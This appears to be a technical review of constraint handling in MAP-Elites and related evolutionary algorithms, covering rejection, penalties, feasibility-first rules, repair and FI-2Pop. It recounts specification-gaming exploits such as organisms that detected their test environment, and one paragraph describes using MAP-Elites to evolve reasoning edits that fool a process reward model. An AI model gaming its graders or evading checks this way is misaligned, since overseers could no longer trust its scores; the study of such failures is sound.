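# Constraints in MAP-Elites: feasibility archives, penalties and the exclusion of exploit solutions

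## MAP-Elites, constraints and exploit solutions

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) is a search algorithm that returns a grid of good solutions, each of a different kind, whereas an ordinary optimizer returns one. Mouret and Clune (2015) gave the first full description of it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. An engineer who wants a fast robot can use it to find the fastest one for every combination of height and weight. Researchers have used it for walking gaits, soft robots and game levels, and more recently to collect training examples for language models. *DEI* (2026), which evolves small programs that battle one another in simulated computer memory, still describes it as the canonical quality-diversity algorithm.

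MAP-Elites ranks solutions by score alone, so a solution that is broken or exploits a loophole still gets a place in the grid if it scores well. Designers keep such solutions out by adding constraints, which are conditions a solution must meet whatever its score.

### How the search works

The user supplies a fitness function f(x), which is the score that the search tries to raise (for the robot, its speed), and a short list of descriptors, which are measured properties such as height and weight. Cutting each descriptor into intervals gives a grid, the archive, whose compartments are its cells. A cell holds at most one solution, its elite: the best-scoring solution found so far with those descriptor values. The loop runs like this:

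1. Generate a batch of random solutions. Measure the fitness and descriptors of each, and put it in the cell that matches its descriptors. Where several land in the same cell, keep the fittest.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
3. Change the copy at random, or mix it with a second elite.
4. Measure the new solution's fitness and descriptors, often by running it in a simulator.
5. If the matching cell is empty, store the new solution there. If the cell has an occupant, store the new solution only if its fitness is higher, and discard the occupant. Go back to step 2 until the computing budget runs out.

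A candidate must be evaluated before its cell is known, so the search cannot simply visit the cells in turn. In *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) formally define the goal as finding, for every descriptor value b, the x with the highest f(x) among those whose descriptors equal b. They hypothesise that solving these problems together works better than solving them one by one, because good solutions for neighbouring cells tend to resemble each other.

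Mouret and Clune found some support for this when they evolved neural networks to recognize patterns on a tiny artificial retina. Most elites had parents from nearby cells, but lineages often passed through many regions of the grid. A mediocre solution in one cell can therefore be an ancestor of an excellent one in another. A constraint that discards every broken solution also prevents any descendants those solutions would have had.

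Coverage and QD-score are recurring measures of success in this literature. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a solution. In *EliteReplay* (2026), which uses MAP-Elites to gather varied, verified answers for training language models, the number of occupied cells grew from 1,132 after the initial sampling to 2,708 after eight rounds of mutation. *Quality Diversity* (2016) established the QD-score as a way to compare algorithms, and *A discretization free metric for assessing Quality Diversity algorithms* (2023) defines it as "the sum of the fitness of all the filled cells".

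A cell can stay empty because no solution has its descriptor values, or because the search failed to find one that does. With constraints, a cell can also stay empty because every solution that belongs there violates a constraint. Low coverage is then the correct result, so coverage is hard to compare between runs with and without constraints.

### The constrained problem

The standard way to write a constrained problem is:

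maximize f(x)
subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m, and h_j(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, p

If a metal bracket must weigh at most 2 kg and measure exactly 30 cm, the weight limit becomes g(x) = weight − 2 and the length rule becomes h(x) = length − 30. A numerical search almost never hits an exact value, so Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019), in *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, follow a common benchmark and count an equality as met when |h_j(x)| is at most a tolerance ε of 0.0001. (They minimize f; maximizing it instead changes only its sign.) A solution is feasible if it meets every stated constraint, within tolerance, and infeasible otherwise.

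The total violation is a number for how far a solution is from feasibility:

v(x) = Σ_i max(0, g_i(x)) + Σ_j H_j(x)

Here H_j(x) equals |h_j(x)| when that exceeds ε, and zero otherwise. A bracket of the right length that weighs 2.3 kg has v = 0.3, and a feasible bracket has v = 0. Fioravanzo and Iacca divide the sum by the number of constraints, m + p, which leaves the order of solutions within one problem unchanged. The choice of units does affect the order, because when length is measured in millimetres, a small error in length adds more to the sum than a serious excess of weight. Designers therefore often rescale each constraint before summing.

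No term in the formula for mean violation can be negative, yet Fioravanzo and Iacca's results for the ten-dimensional benchmark problems include mean violations of about −81 and −130. Presumably the code added up signed values. They also ranked infeasible solutions by mean violation to pick out the best, median and worst runs, so the error may have distorted those rankings.

A checker is the procedure that decides whether a constraint is met. It can be a formula (as with the bracket), a simulator, a game-playing agent or a learned model. *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) describes a design tool for dungeon games that treats a dungeon as feasible when a path leads from the initial room to every other passable tile. Its checker searches for these paths and returns yes or no. Constraints on game content are usually pass-or-fail, according to *Procedural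 Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019).

Descriptors can easily be mistaken for constraints because both sort solutions by their properties. In the dungeon tool, one descriptor is how symmetrical a room's walls are. A lopsided room breaks no constraint and competes in a cell for lopsided rooms, whereas a room that nobody can enter breaks a constraint whichever cell it falls in.

### What makes a solution an exploit

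An exploit solution scores well in a way the designer did not want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes of evolutionary search surprising the people who ran it, and many of the anecdotes describe exploits. In one, a search for lens systems met every formal specification of the problem and outperformed two published families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

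The lens was feasible because no rule mentioned thickness, and its score was real. An invalid solution, by contrast, fails a stated condition, like a dungeon with a sealed-off room, and a correct checker catches it. Some are cruder, such as malformed outputs. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs to raise a score, and the scoring code rejects these outputs before it computes anything.

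Nor is every strange solution an exploit. MAP-Elites once searched for gaits for a six-legged robot, with the share of time that each foot touched the ground as the six descriptors. The team assumed that nothing could fill the cell where all six feet touch the ground 0% of the time. The search filled it with a robot that flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. (The evaluation ignored the first few tenths of a second, which gave the robot time to turn over.)

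Lehman and colleagues classify this gait as an unexpected but valid solution. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that shares Lehman and Clune as authors, calls it an exploit. Both labels are defensible. The project's goal was a stock of gaits that a robot could fall back on after damage, so walking on elbows is useful. If the robot had to carry a load on its back, the gait would be worthless. Whether a solution is an exploit or a welcome surprise depends on the designer's purpose, which neither the fitness nor the descriptors contain.

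### Why the archive does not exclude exploits

In the early 1990s the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, scoring them by their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead of learning to walk, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over. Put that exploit into an archive of three cells, with body height as the descriptor and distance covered as the fitness. The distances here are invented:

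| Cell (body height) | Best walker | Best faller | Elite stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 0.4 m | walker |
| 0.5 to 1.5 m | 1.8 m | 1.2 m | walker |
| over 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m | faller |

A search for the single best creature would return the tall faller. MAP-Elites also keeps two walkers, because the tall faller never competes with them. *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* (2026) describes the general principle that solutions compete only with others that have similar descriptors. This protects the walkers without any constraint.

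It does not help the third cell. The tall walker is gone, and a later one that achieves 2.5 m will not be admitted either. But coverage stays at three cells out of three and the QD-score rises from 5.3 to 6.8, so anyone who watches only those two numbers would think the archive was improving.

An exploit with a low score can still enter the archive if the search finds it early. If the search has not yet found a short walker, a short faller that covers 0.4 m fills the first cell, because an empty cell accepts any solution, and coverage goes up. A walker will eventually replace it. The tall faller stays, and with three filled cells and random selection, it is the parent of about a third of all new solutions.

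Local competition also fails where exploits win in every cell. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) deliberately built such an archive to probe a process reward model, a learned model that grades the steps in a chain of reasoning. The grid crossed five types of edit to the reasoning with five edit sizes, and fitness measured how much an edit fooled the grader. The MAP-Elites loop was unchanged apart from the fitness function, and it kept the strongest attack in each explored cell. The paper notes that coverage of those 25 cells describes that grid, not all the ways the grader can fail. Likewise, any full archive is full only with respect to its chosen descriptors, which is no evidence that its elites are not exploits.

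### A constraint is a second specification

The obvious remedy for the falling creatures is a constraint, such as a rule that a creature's centre of mass may drop by at most 10 cm during the test. (Sims changed the test instead, letting each creature settle before he rewarded motion.) A tall creature that falls over now violates the constraint by a large margin. Depending on the method, the search might reject it, subtract a penalty from its fitness, or, as in the FI-2Pop genetic algorithm, breed it in a separate population of infeasible solutions. With any of these methods, the designer has written a second specification in addition to the fitness function. It has its own checker and can fail much as the fitness function did.

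Constraints can omit rules that their designers took for granted. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, was given a limit on how much processor time a program could use. It produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. Dharna and colleagues explain that designers leave implicit whatever a person would respect anyway, but only implemented rules limit the search.

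The checker can also measure the wrong thing, even when the rule is clear. The researcher Charles Ofria, working with self-copying digital organisms, wanted to stop mutations from speeding up replication. His system tested every mutant in an isolated environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always presented the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they encountered those inputs. Ofria randomized the inputs, but the organisms then performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so they sometimes passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing offenders in real time.

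Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One source was that the checker tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere, so the search could violate it between those points.

A constraint can also exclude too much. Simulated walking tasks often end a trial as soon as the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time on robots that have fallen. Dharna and colleagues report that when one team removed this cutoff, the simulated humanoid fell over at once and learned to glide along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. The cutoff had excluded a gait that works. The 10 cm rule above would likewise exclude a creature that lies down and crawls.

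Getting the specification right can take more effort than the search itself. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), another project with AlphaEvolve, the most time-consuming part was revising the scoring setup until it matched the intended mathematical goal. *Evolving Local Corrections* notes that the search can range freely, but only "once the checker is correct".

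Patching exploits has had mixed results. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model to forbid this, the next results broke a different physical law, and the collaboration ended there. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), on automated testing of the ice-hockey game NHL26, describes a similar sequence, in which developers have to fix one exploit before retraining reveals the next. But GenProg produced properly repaired programs after enough corrections to its tests, and Sims's creatures learned to move without breaking the laws of physics. When a designer adds a constraint to MAP-Elites, the cells that the exploits held may therefore go to solutions the designer wanted or to another exploit that no constraint covers.

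## Rejecting, penalizing or repairing infeasible solutions in one archive

A designer can enforce a constraint in MAP-Elites without changing the archive's structure, by changing how the search handles each new solution before storing it. The search can reject infeasible solutions, lower their scores, compare them with the cell's current solution under a different rule, or repair them until they are feasible. Researchers developed all of these methods for evolutionary algorithms that look for one best solution. Some work differently in an archive, because MAP-Elites places a new solution in an empty cell whatever its score.

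### Rejection

The simplest option is to run the checker on each new solution and discard those with v > 0. Evolutionary-computation researchers call this the death penalty. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses the death penalty in a MAP-Elites search for workspace layouts that make it easier for a robot to predict where a person is heading. The search verifies that each layout has valid paths between the workstations before adding it to the archive.

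Rejecting infeasible solutions is simple. Michalewicz pointed out in the mid-1990s, in *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques*, that the designer then doesn't have to decide how good an infeasible solution is or how it compares with a feasible one. Rejection also ensures that coverage includes only cells whose solutions passed the checker.

To reject an infeasible solution, MAP-Elites has to keep it out of the archive, not just give it a low fitness. Mashak and Schrum (2026), in *Agentic Optimization*, had language models configure evolutionary algorithms for engineering problems, with a choice of three constraint modes called penalty, death and hard. Their death mode gives a violating candidate the worst possible fitness, so it uses up an evaluation but the algorithm cannot select it as a parent. In MAP-Elites, such a candidate could still fill an empty cell and become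 a parent.

Rejection can stop a search from starting. One of Mashak and Schrum's problems was to design a drug molecule weighing at least 300 daltons. Random molecules in their encoding average around 90, so the death mode would have eliminated the entire initial population. With no elites to copy, the search could only have gone on sampling at random. For their baseline runs, Mashak and Schrum chose the hard mode, which enforces the limit while the molecules are being built.

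Equality constraints cause the same trouble. If the bracket must measure 30 cm to within 0.0001 cm, and the search draws lengths uniformly between 20 and 40 cm, about one bracket in 100,000 will pass. Michalewicz advised that rejection may work reasonably well when the feasible region is convex (a straight line between two feasible solutions never leaves it) and makes up a reasonable share of the search space.

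Rejecting infeasible solutions also removes intermediate steps. Suppose a game level must contain exactly one key, and each mutation changes one tile. Moving the key takes two mutations, one to delete it and one to place it elsewhere, and whichever comes first leaves the level with no key or with two. Rejection discards that level, so the key can never move. Michalewicz noted that a search can often reach the optimum more easily if it may cross an infeasible region.

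Rejection has nevertheless helped in searches for variety. Novelty search, an older relative of MAP-Elites, selects solutions for being unlike earlier ones and ignores fitness. In 2010 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley added minimal criteria to it, so a solution that fails a problem-specific test may not reproduce, however novel it is. In two maze-navigation experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or fitness-based search.

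*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) tested how such a criterion, in this case a minimum fitness, affects a collection of houses. With no minimum, average fitness fell after the first generation and stayed low, ending at 0.033. With a minimum of 0.1 or 0.2, it rose slowly until about the 500th generation. The best house's fitness hardly changed, at 0.564 without a minimum and 0.574 and 0.568 with one. Plain novelty search found more novel houses, so the criterion raised average fitness but lost some variety. The effect in MAP-Elites would probably be smaller, because competition within cells already raises average fitness.

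### Penalties

A penalty keeps infeasible solutions in play but lowers their scores. The search compares solutions by

F(x) = f(x) − λv(x)

where the weight λ sets how much each unit of violation costs. Take an archive of two cells. The search has found a feasible and an infeasible solution for cell 1, but only an infeasible one for cell 2:

| Solution | f | v | F at λ = 2 | F at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
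| Cell 1, feasible | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cell 1, infeasible | 80 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Cell 2, infeasible | 80 | 10 | 60 | 40 |

In cell 1, the infeasible solution wins at λ = 2 and loses at λ = 4. The outcome changes at λ = 3, where 80 − 10λ = 50.

The penalty weight makes no difference in cell 2. At λ = 1,000 the infeasible solution has F = −9,920, but it still takes the cell because the cell is otherwise empty. If every design that belongs there is infeasible, the solution may stay permanently. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a heavy penalty removes such a solution because the whole population competes for the same places. In MAP-Elites, a penalty only ranks solutions within a cell, so it cannot keep an infeasible solution out of an empty one.

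Infeasible elites inflate coverage. The two-cell archive has 100% coverage at any λ, although only one of its elites is feasible at λ = 4 and neither is at λ = 2. A designer who uses penalties therefore has to delete the infeasible elites before counting filled cells. At λ = 2, this leaves cell 1 empty, because the search has already discarded the feasible solution that scored 50. To keep such solutions, the designer would have to maintain a separate record of the best feasible solution for each cell.

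Keeping the penalized solution in cell 2 also has a benefit. MAP-Elites picks parents at random, so even an enormous penalty does not reduce that solution's chance of being picked, and its descendants may be feasible.

Choosing λ is hard even for a single optimum. Michalewicz reports a "minimal penalty rule", which is to set the penalty just above the level below which infeasible solutions come out best, and adds that the rule is difficult to implement. An archive makes it harder, because every cell has its own switching point. For a feasible and an infeasible solution in the same cell, that point is the difference in their fitness divided by the violation. If the infeasible solution in cell 1 had v = 0.1, the switch would come at λ = 300. No single weight is just high enough everywhere. (Pass-or-fail constraints are easier. If every infeasible solution has v = 1, any λ larger than the whole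 range of the fitness function makes feasible solutions win every contest.)

The size of the violation may also be a poor guide to how promising a solution is. Michalewicz's example is a knapsack with a weight limit of 99. Two overfull knapsacks hold goods of equal value, but one weighs 100 and the other 105. A penalty on excess weight favours the first. But if the first contains five items of 20 units each, making it feasible means removing a fifth of the load. The second may contain a nearly worthless item of 6 units, and removing it brings the weight down to 99.

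Several researchers have tried to avoid a fixed weight. Michalewicz describes one scheme in which the penalty grows with the number of generations, and another in which it falls after the best solution has been feasible for several consecutive generations and rises after it has been infeasible for the same number. In an archive, each change of λ would require recalculating F for every elite, since otherwise new solutions would be compared with scores from an outdated formula. This takes little computation if the archive stores f and v separately.

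Mashak and Schrum's penalty mode also uses a fixed penalty weight, but it measures each violation relative to the limit. A candidate that exceeds a limit by a fraction r loses 0.25r in fitness. A 2.3 kg bracket is 15% over its 2 kg limit and loses 0.0375, whether mass is measured in kilograms or grams. The effect of the deduction still depends on the scale of the fitness function. It could matter when fitness runs from 0 to 1 but would be negligible in the two-cell example.

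Kimbrough and colleagues argue for breeding feasible and infeasible solutions separately, partly because penalties are hard to set. Designers have still used penalties, for example in archives of airfoils and power grids.

### Putting feasible solutions first

In 2000 the engineer Kalyanmoy Deb proposed a way to compare solutions without any weight:

1. A feasible solution beats an infeasible one.
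2. Of two feasible solutions, the one with the higher fitness wins.
3. Of two infeasible solutions, the one with the smaller violation wins.

In cell 1 the feasible solution now wins, whatever the infeasible one scores. In cell 2 the infeasible solution, with f = 80 and v = 10, still gets in, but under the third rule a newcomer with f = 30 and v = 2 replaces it, so the cell moves towards feasibility. The designer still has to filter the final archive, but filtering no longer empties a cell for which a feasible solution was found, because an infeasible solution can never replace a feasible one. With a pass-or-fail checker, all infeasible solutions tie under the third rule, and the first to arrive keeps the cell until a feasible one appears.

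Earlier systems had also put feasible solutions first. Michalewicz reports that they produced good results, but he doubted that a feasible solution far from the optimum should always outrank an infeasible one close to the optimum. In planning a robot's route, for example, this ordering would place a long detour that avoids every obstacle above a nearly perfect path that clips a corner, although the second path may be much easier to turn into a good one.

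*Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics* (Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert, 2026) raises a different objection. Its method, IMAP-IGS, searches for the single plan, such as a schedule for offshore vessels, that best suits several stakeholders. Early in a run on a tightly constrained problem, every candidate may be infeasible, so a rule that puts feasible candidates first cannot distinguish between them. This objection applies only to Deb's first rule. His third rule does rank infeasible candidates, but only by violation, ignoring how good they are otherwise.

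Timp and colleagues give each candidate a feasibility score based on its total violation, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1:

- A feasible candidate scores 100.
- A candidate with a violation of at most 0.000001 scores 10.
- Beyond that, the score is 10 / (1 + 2d^1.5), where d is the violation in excess of 0.000001. It falls to about 5.9 at half the maximum violation and to 3.3 at the maximum.

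The drop from 100 to 10 is deliberate. Timp and colleagues argue that an infeasible plan is not a valid decision, however small its violation, so stakeholder preference should not make up for it. If the score rose smoothly to 100 at the boundary, a slightly infeasible candidate could outrank a feasible one. Among infeasible candidates, the score still slopes towards feasibility to guide the search. A fixed penalty for any infeasible solution would create a comparable gap in MAP-Elites. If that penalty were above 30, the feasible solution would win cell 1 whatever the size of the violation, and cell 2 would keep its occupant.

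The search normally gives half the weight to the feasibility score and half to stakeholder preferences. To test this choice, Timp and colleagues compared ten settings of their algorithm on three benchmark problems, with 90 runs for each setting. A setting won when its best feasible solution was the most preferred of the ten, so by chance each setting would win about 10% of the time.

| Weight on feasibility | Final population feasible | Runs with no feasible result | Share of wins |
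|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43.2% | 56.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.50 | 88.3% | 0% | 11.1% |
| 0.75 | 98.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

More than half the runs never found a feasible solution when the penalty weight was too low, while too high a weight made nearly every solution feasible but lowered their quality. A designer who looked only at the share of feasible solutions would have picked the highest weight. Making the score fall more steeply with constraint violation also did harm, leaving 11.1% of runs with no feasible solution. All ten settings included the gap, so these runs did not test its effect, and the case for it rests on the argument.

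### A tolerance that shrinks

Deb's rules discard a promising infeasible solution as soon as any feasible rival appears. The ε-constraint method delays this by treating any total violation up to a tolerance ε as zero and reducing ε during the run. This ε is separate from the fixed tolerance on equality constraints. If two solutions are both within ε, the method keeps the fitter one; otherwise it keeps the one with the smaller total violation.

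The difficulty is to know in advance what counts as a small violation. Tao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RDEx-CSOP*, take the answer from the search itself. Their algorithm is a form of differential evolution, which creates new candidates by adding scaled differences between existing ones. It sorts its N current elite solutions by violation and sets ε to the k-th smallest, where

k = max(1, ⌊0.8 · N · (1 − t)²⌋)

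and t is the share of the evaluation budget already spent. At the start, at least about 80% of these solutions count as feasible. Halfway through, the figure is about 20%. Once 80% of the budget is gone, ε is zero. If at least k solutions are truly feasible before then, the k-th smallest violation is already zero and the tolerance vanishes early.

RDEx-CSOP achieved the highest total score of four algorithms on the 28 problems of a 2025 competition. Its advantage was mainly speed. The quality of the final solutions did not differ significantly between the four (p = 0.408), and one rival scored slightly higher in the constraints category. The four algorithms differ in many other respects, so the ranking cannot show how much the tolerance rule contributed.

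*Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes a similar schedule for minimal criteria. The fitness a robot controller needs to reproduce starts at the lowest possible value, so every controller qualifies. It then rises during the run, following a chosen percentile of the population's fitness.

Shrinking the tolerance ε during a run is riskier in an archive than in a large population, because each cell keeps only one solution. Suppose ε is 12 early in the run. Both solutions in cell 1 then count as feasible, so the one with f = 80 replaces the one with f = 50. When ε falls below 10, the remaining solution counts as infeasible, and the search has to find a feasible replacement in the time left. A population of several hundred may well still contain feasible solutions similar to the one that was lost. The schedule does not affect cell 2, because its solution has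 no competitor and stays in the cell whatever the value of ε.

### Repair

Repair turns an infeasible solution into a similar feasible one. A simple method for numerical problems is to move the solution towards one known to be feasible. Genocop III, a system that Michalewicz co-developed, tries the point halfway between the two, then the point three quarters of the way to the feasible one, and so on until the constraints hold.

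Game levels need more elaborate repair. In *Video Game Level Repair via Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) trained a generative adversarial network, a neural network that learns to imitate examples, on 50 human-made levels for a simplified version of *The Legend of Zelda* in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door. Only 24.3% of the network's levels were playable. They then passed each level to an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities for which a solver finds the whole-number solution that minimizes a chosen quantity.

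The program has a variable for every combination of tile and object type, which is 1 if that type of object is on the tile and 0 if not. Each tile's variables must add up to 1, so every tile holds exactly one object. Other rules require one player, one key and one door, a wall around the edge, and enemies on less than 60% of the available space.

Reachability is harder to encode because "there is a path" is not a linear formula. Zhang and colleagues express it as a flow. The player's tile supplies the flow, and the key and the door each demand one unit. Flow passes between neighbouring tiles but cannot leave a wall or a door. If both demands are met, the player has a path to the door and a path to the key that does not run through the door.

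Among levels that obey the rules, the solver picks the one with the smallest edit distance from the original, where deleting an object adds 10 and moving it by one tile adds 1. In one level it swapped an enemy with a neighbouring wall, whereas a program that only counted changed tiles would have replaced the enemy with a wall. The solver can also move the key that could never move under rejection, because it makes all its changes at once.

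Repair took an average of 0.13 seconds per level and made all 1,000 levels playable. It raised the share that were both playable and unique from 12.9% to 85.1%. Most of the remaining duplicates were already identical when the network generated them. Repair created the others, because levels that differed only in which piece of the outer wall was missing became identical once the solver filled the gaps.

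*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of repair inside a quality-diversity search. The search generates kitchens for a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which a robot and a simulated human prepare and deliver two orders of soup. It uses CMA-ME, a variant of MAP-Elites that learns which changes are filling the archive and makes more of them. CMA-ME varies a list of numbers, the latent code, which the neural network turns into a kitchen. Before the simulation runs, the integer program repairs the kitchen so that, among other things, both players can reach the key objects. Fitness depends on how many orders the pair delivers and how quickly, and the descriptors measure how evenly they share the work.

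Fitness and descriptors therefore describe the repaired kitchen, while the archive stores the unrepaired code as the elite. The fitness function does not have to reward playability, so Fontaine and colleagues could search for kitchens where the team does well or badly. Two different codes may produce the same kitchen after repair and compete for the same cell, so some evaluations add nothing. A small change to a code can also lead the solver to a different repair, which may put the kitchen in a distant cell.

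Repair can also determine which cells can be filled. If a designer used the share of space occupied by enemies as a descriptor for the *Zelda* levels, no repaired level could reach the cells above 60%. Repaired solutions often only barely meet their constraints. Here, levels that started above the limit would tend to end up just below it, because the solver changes no more than it must.

The other choice is to replace the original solution with its repaired version, which then becomes the parent of later solutions. Michalewicz cites evidence that this is often extremely fast, but that on some functions it settles on a local optimum, while using the repair only for evaluation finds the global one. Researchers have also tried replacing only some of the originals. One proposed replacing 5%, but many later experiments did not support that figure, and the first tests of Genocop III favoured 15%.

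Every problem needs its own repair procedure, and Michalewicz warned that for most scheduling and timetabling problems, repairing a solution may be as hard as solving the problem. Repair also guarantees only that a solution satisfies the rules in the program. All of Fontaine and colleagues' kitchens satisfied the solvability constraints, but in some cells of the archive the simulated team delivered only one of its two orders. Zhang and colleagues' rules would allow a level with the player, key and door side by side, which would be no fun to play. In their levels, the shortest path from key to door averaged 8.6 steps after repair, compared with 12.5 in the human-made levels.

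Sometimes a designer can prevent infeasible solutions from arising, as in Mashak and Schrum's hard mode. For the knapsack problem, Michalewicz describes an encoding in which each entry in a list means "take this item if it still fits". Any list, including a mutated one, therefore produces a feasible load.

Direct comparisons of these options are scarce. In Mashak and Schrum's experiments, language models could choose a mode for each constraint, while the standard algorithms always used the penalty mode on the engineering benchmarks. Three of the five models did at least as well as every standard algorithm on the combined results. But no experiment changed only the constraint mode, and Mashak and Schrum think population size is the most likely cause of the gains. Their results on a rocket-injector design problem support this explanation, because the problem has no constraints and two of the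 models still beat the best standard algorithm on one of the two quality measures.

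## Breeding feasible and infeasible solutions separately

Penalties and Deb's rules both make feasible and infeasible solutions compete for the same places. The feasible-infeasible two-population genetic algorithm (FI-2Pop) instead keeps them in separate populations and scores each population differently. Like other genetic algorithms, it produces new solutions, called children, by mixing and mutating parents picked according to their scores. It searches for a single best solution and has no archive, but constrained MAP-Elites later placed the same two populations in every cell.

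### How FI-2Pop works

Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, use 50 solutions in each population. Their procedure runs like this:

1. Generate random solutions, run the checker on each, and sort them into the two populations. Make up to 5,000 attempts to fill each one, and start even if a population is short.
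2. Pick parents from the feasible population by fitness alone, and produce 50 children.
3. Check every child. Feasible children form the next feasible population. Infeasible children join the infeasible population, which then shrinks back to 50, favouring small violations.
4. Pick parents from the infeasible population by violation alone, ignoring fitness, and produce 50 more children.
5. Check these too. Infeasible children stay with their parents. Feasible ones join the feasible population, which shrinks back to 50, favouring high fitness. Go back to step 2.

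A feasible solution never mates with an infeasible one. The populations mix only when a child's feasibility differs from its parents'. In the game level that must contain exactly one key, a mutation that deletes the key sends the child to the infeasible population. If a later mutation adds a key somewhere else, the resulting child returns to the feasible population with the key in a new position.

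Deb's rules rank solutions within each group the same way FI-2Pop does, but they let any feasible solution displace any infeasible one. FI-2Pop reserves 50 places for infeasible solutions, however many feasible ones there are.

The search can also begin with no feasible solutions. Kimbrough and colleagues mention an earlier project, on a model of a financial product, in which the first feasible solution appeared only after more than 2,500 generations. If infeasible solutions had been rejected, that search would have been sampling at random until then. FI-2Pop loses this advantage with a pass-or-fail checker, because all infeasible solutions tie, as they do under Deb's third rule. Designers of game content often avoid this by counting the constraints a solution breaks.

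### The case against penalties

Kimbrough and colleagues designed FI-2Pop as an alternative to penalties. Their first objection to penalties is that nobody can derive the right size from basic principles. It seems to lie somewhere between no penalty and rejection, but there is no scale for measuring it.

Their more fundamental objection is that a penalty combines fitness (f) and constraint violation (v) into one score. Suppose one infeasible solution has f = 80 and v = 10, and another has f = 50 and v = 1. With a penalty weight of 2, they score 60 and 48, so the first ranks higher because its fitness outweighs its larger violation. FI-2Pop would rank the second higher because it is much closer to being feasible.

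*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) uses FI-2Pop to search for formulas that fit data while keeping a required shape, such as always rising. The paper uses this method because it requires no penalty tuning or repair procedure and takes less computation than treating constraint violation as a second objective.

When selection ignores fitness, the infeasible population can fill up with solutions that are nearly feasible but otherwise poor. In *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022) tried to prevent this by selecting infeasible parents according to the predicted fitness of their feasible children. They generated spaceships for the sandbox game *Space Engineers*, where blocks may not overlap and a ship needs certain parts, such as a cockpit. Their method records how fit each infeasible parent's feasible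 children are, and a neural network learns from these records to predict that fitness, weighted by the chance that the parent has any feasible children.

The best ship's fitness averaged 2.97 over 20 runs, compared with 2.89 for standard FI-2Pop. The gain is small, and Gallotta and colleagues report no significance test. The method also depends on infeasible parents often producing feasible children, because otherwise the network has little to learn from.

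### Probing the boundary

The other argument for FI-2Pop is that it searches near the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs, where the best solutions often lie. The lightest bracket that can carry a given load, for example, is usually only just strong enough. Selecting for smaller constraint violations moves the infeasible population towards this boundary until some of its children cross it. Those children tend to land just inside because they resemble their parents. They will probably also differ from the solutions already in the feasible population, because the search picked their parents without looking at fitness.

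Kimbrough and colleagues caution that if the optimum lies well inside the feasible region, the infeasible population may only slow the search down. If there are also nearly optimal solutions close to the boundary, the search may settle on those and miss the true optimum. They suggest that rejecting infeasible solutions might work better in such a case.

Solutions just inside the feasibility boundary satisfy their constraints by only a small margin, as repaired levels often do. An inaccurate checker does the most harm near this boundary, where a slight error is enough to let an infeasible solution through.

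An earlier study, *Exploring a Two-Population Genetic Algorithm* (Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues, 2003), gives some evidence that the two populations do exchange useful material. It compared the method with Genocop III, which relies on repair, on 11 problems with ten runs each. The two-population algorithm's median result was better on eight problems, worse on two and equal on one, although some margins were tiny. All 11 problems had only inequality constraints. The study leaves out three others that had equality constraints that were hard to eliminate, where the results were mixed.

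In a representative run, every feasible solution had an infeasible ancestor before 20 generations had passed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in an interbreeding population of 50, one newcomer's descendants can take over within a few generations while keeping very little of its genetic material.

### One run on the Yuan problem

To see what the populations were doing, Kimbrough and colleagues followed a single run in detail on a minimization problem called Yuan. The problem has three continuous variables, four binary variables, and nine constraints besides the limits on individual variables. Its published optimum is 4.5796.

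The best feasible solution had reached 4.6036 by generation 136, about 0.5% above the optimum. After 5,000 generations it was 4.579588, which matches the published value to four decimal places. Each row below averages 100 generations, and each population produced 50 children per generation.

| Generations | Mean violation of the infeasible population | Feasible children of infeasible parents | Infeasible children of feasible parents |
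|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 0.282 | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| 900–999 | 0.201 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
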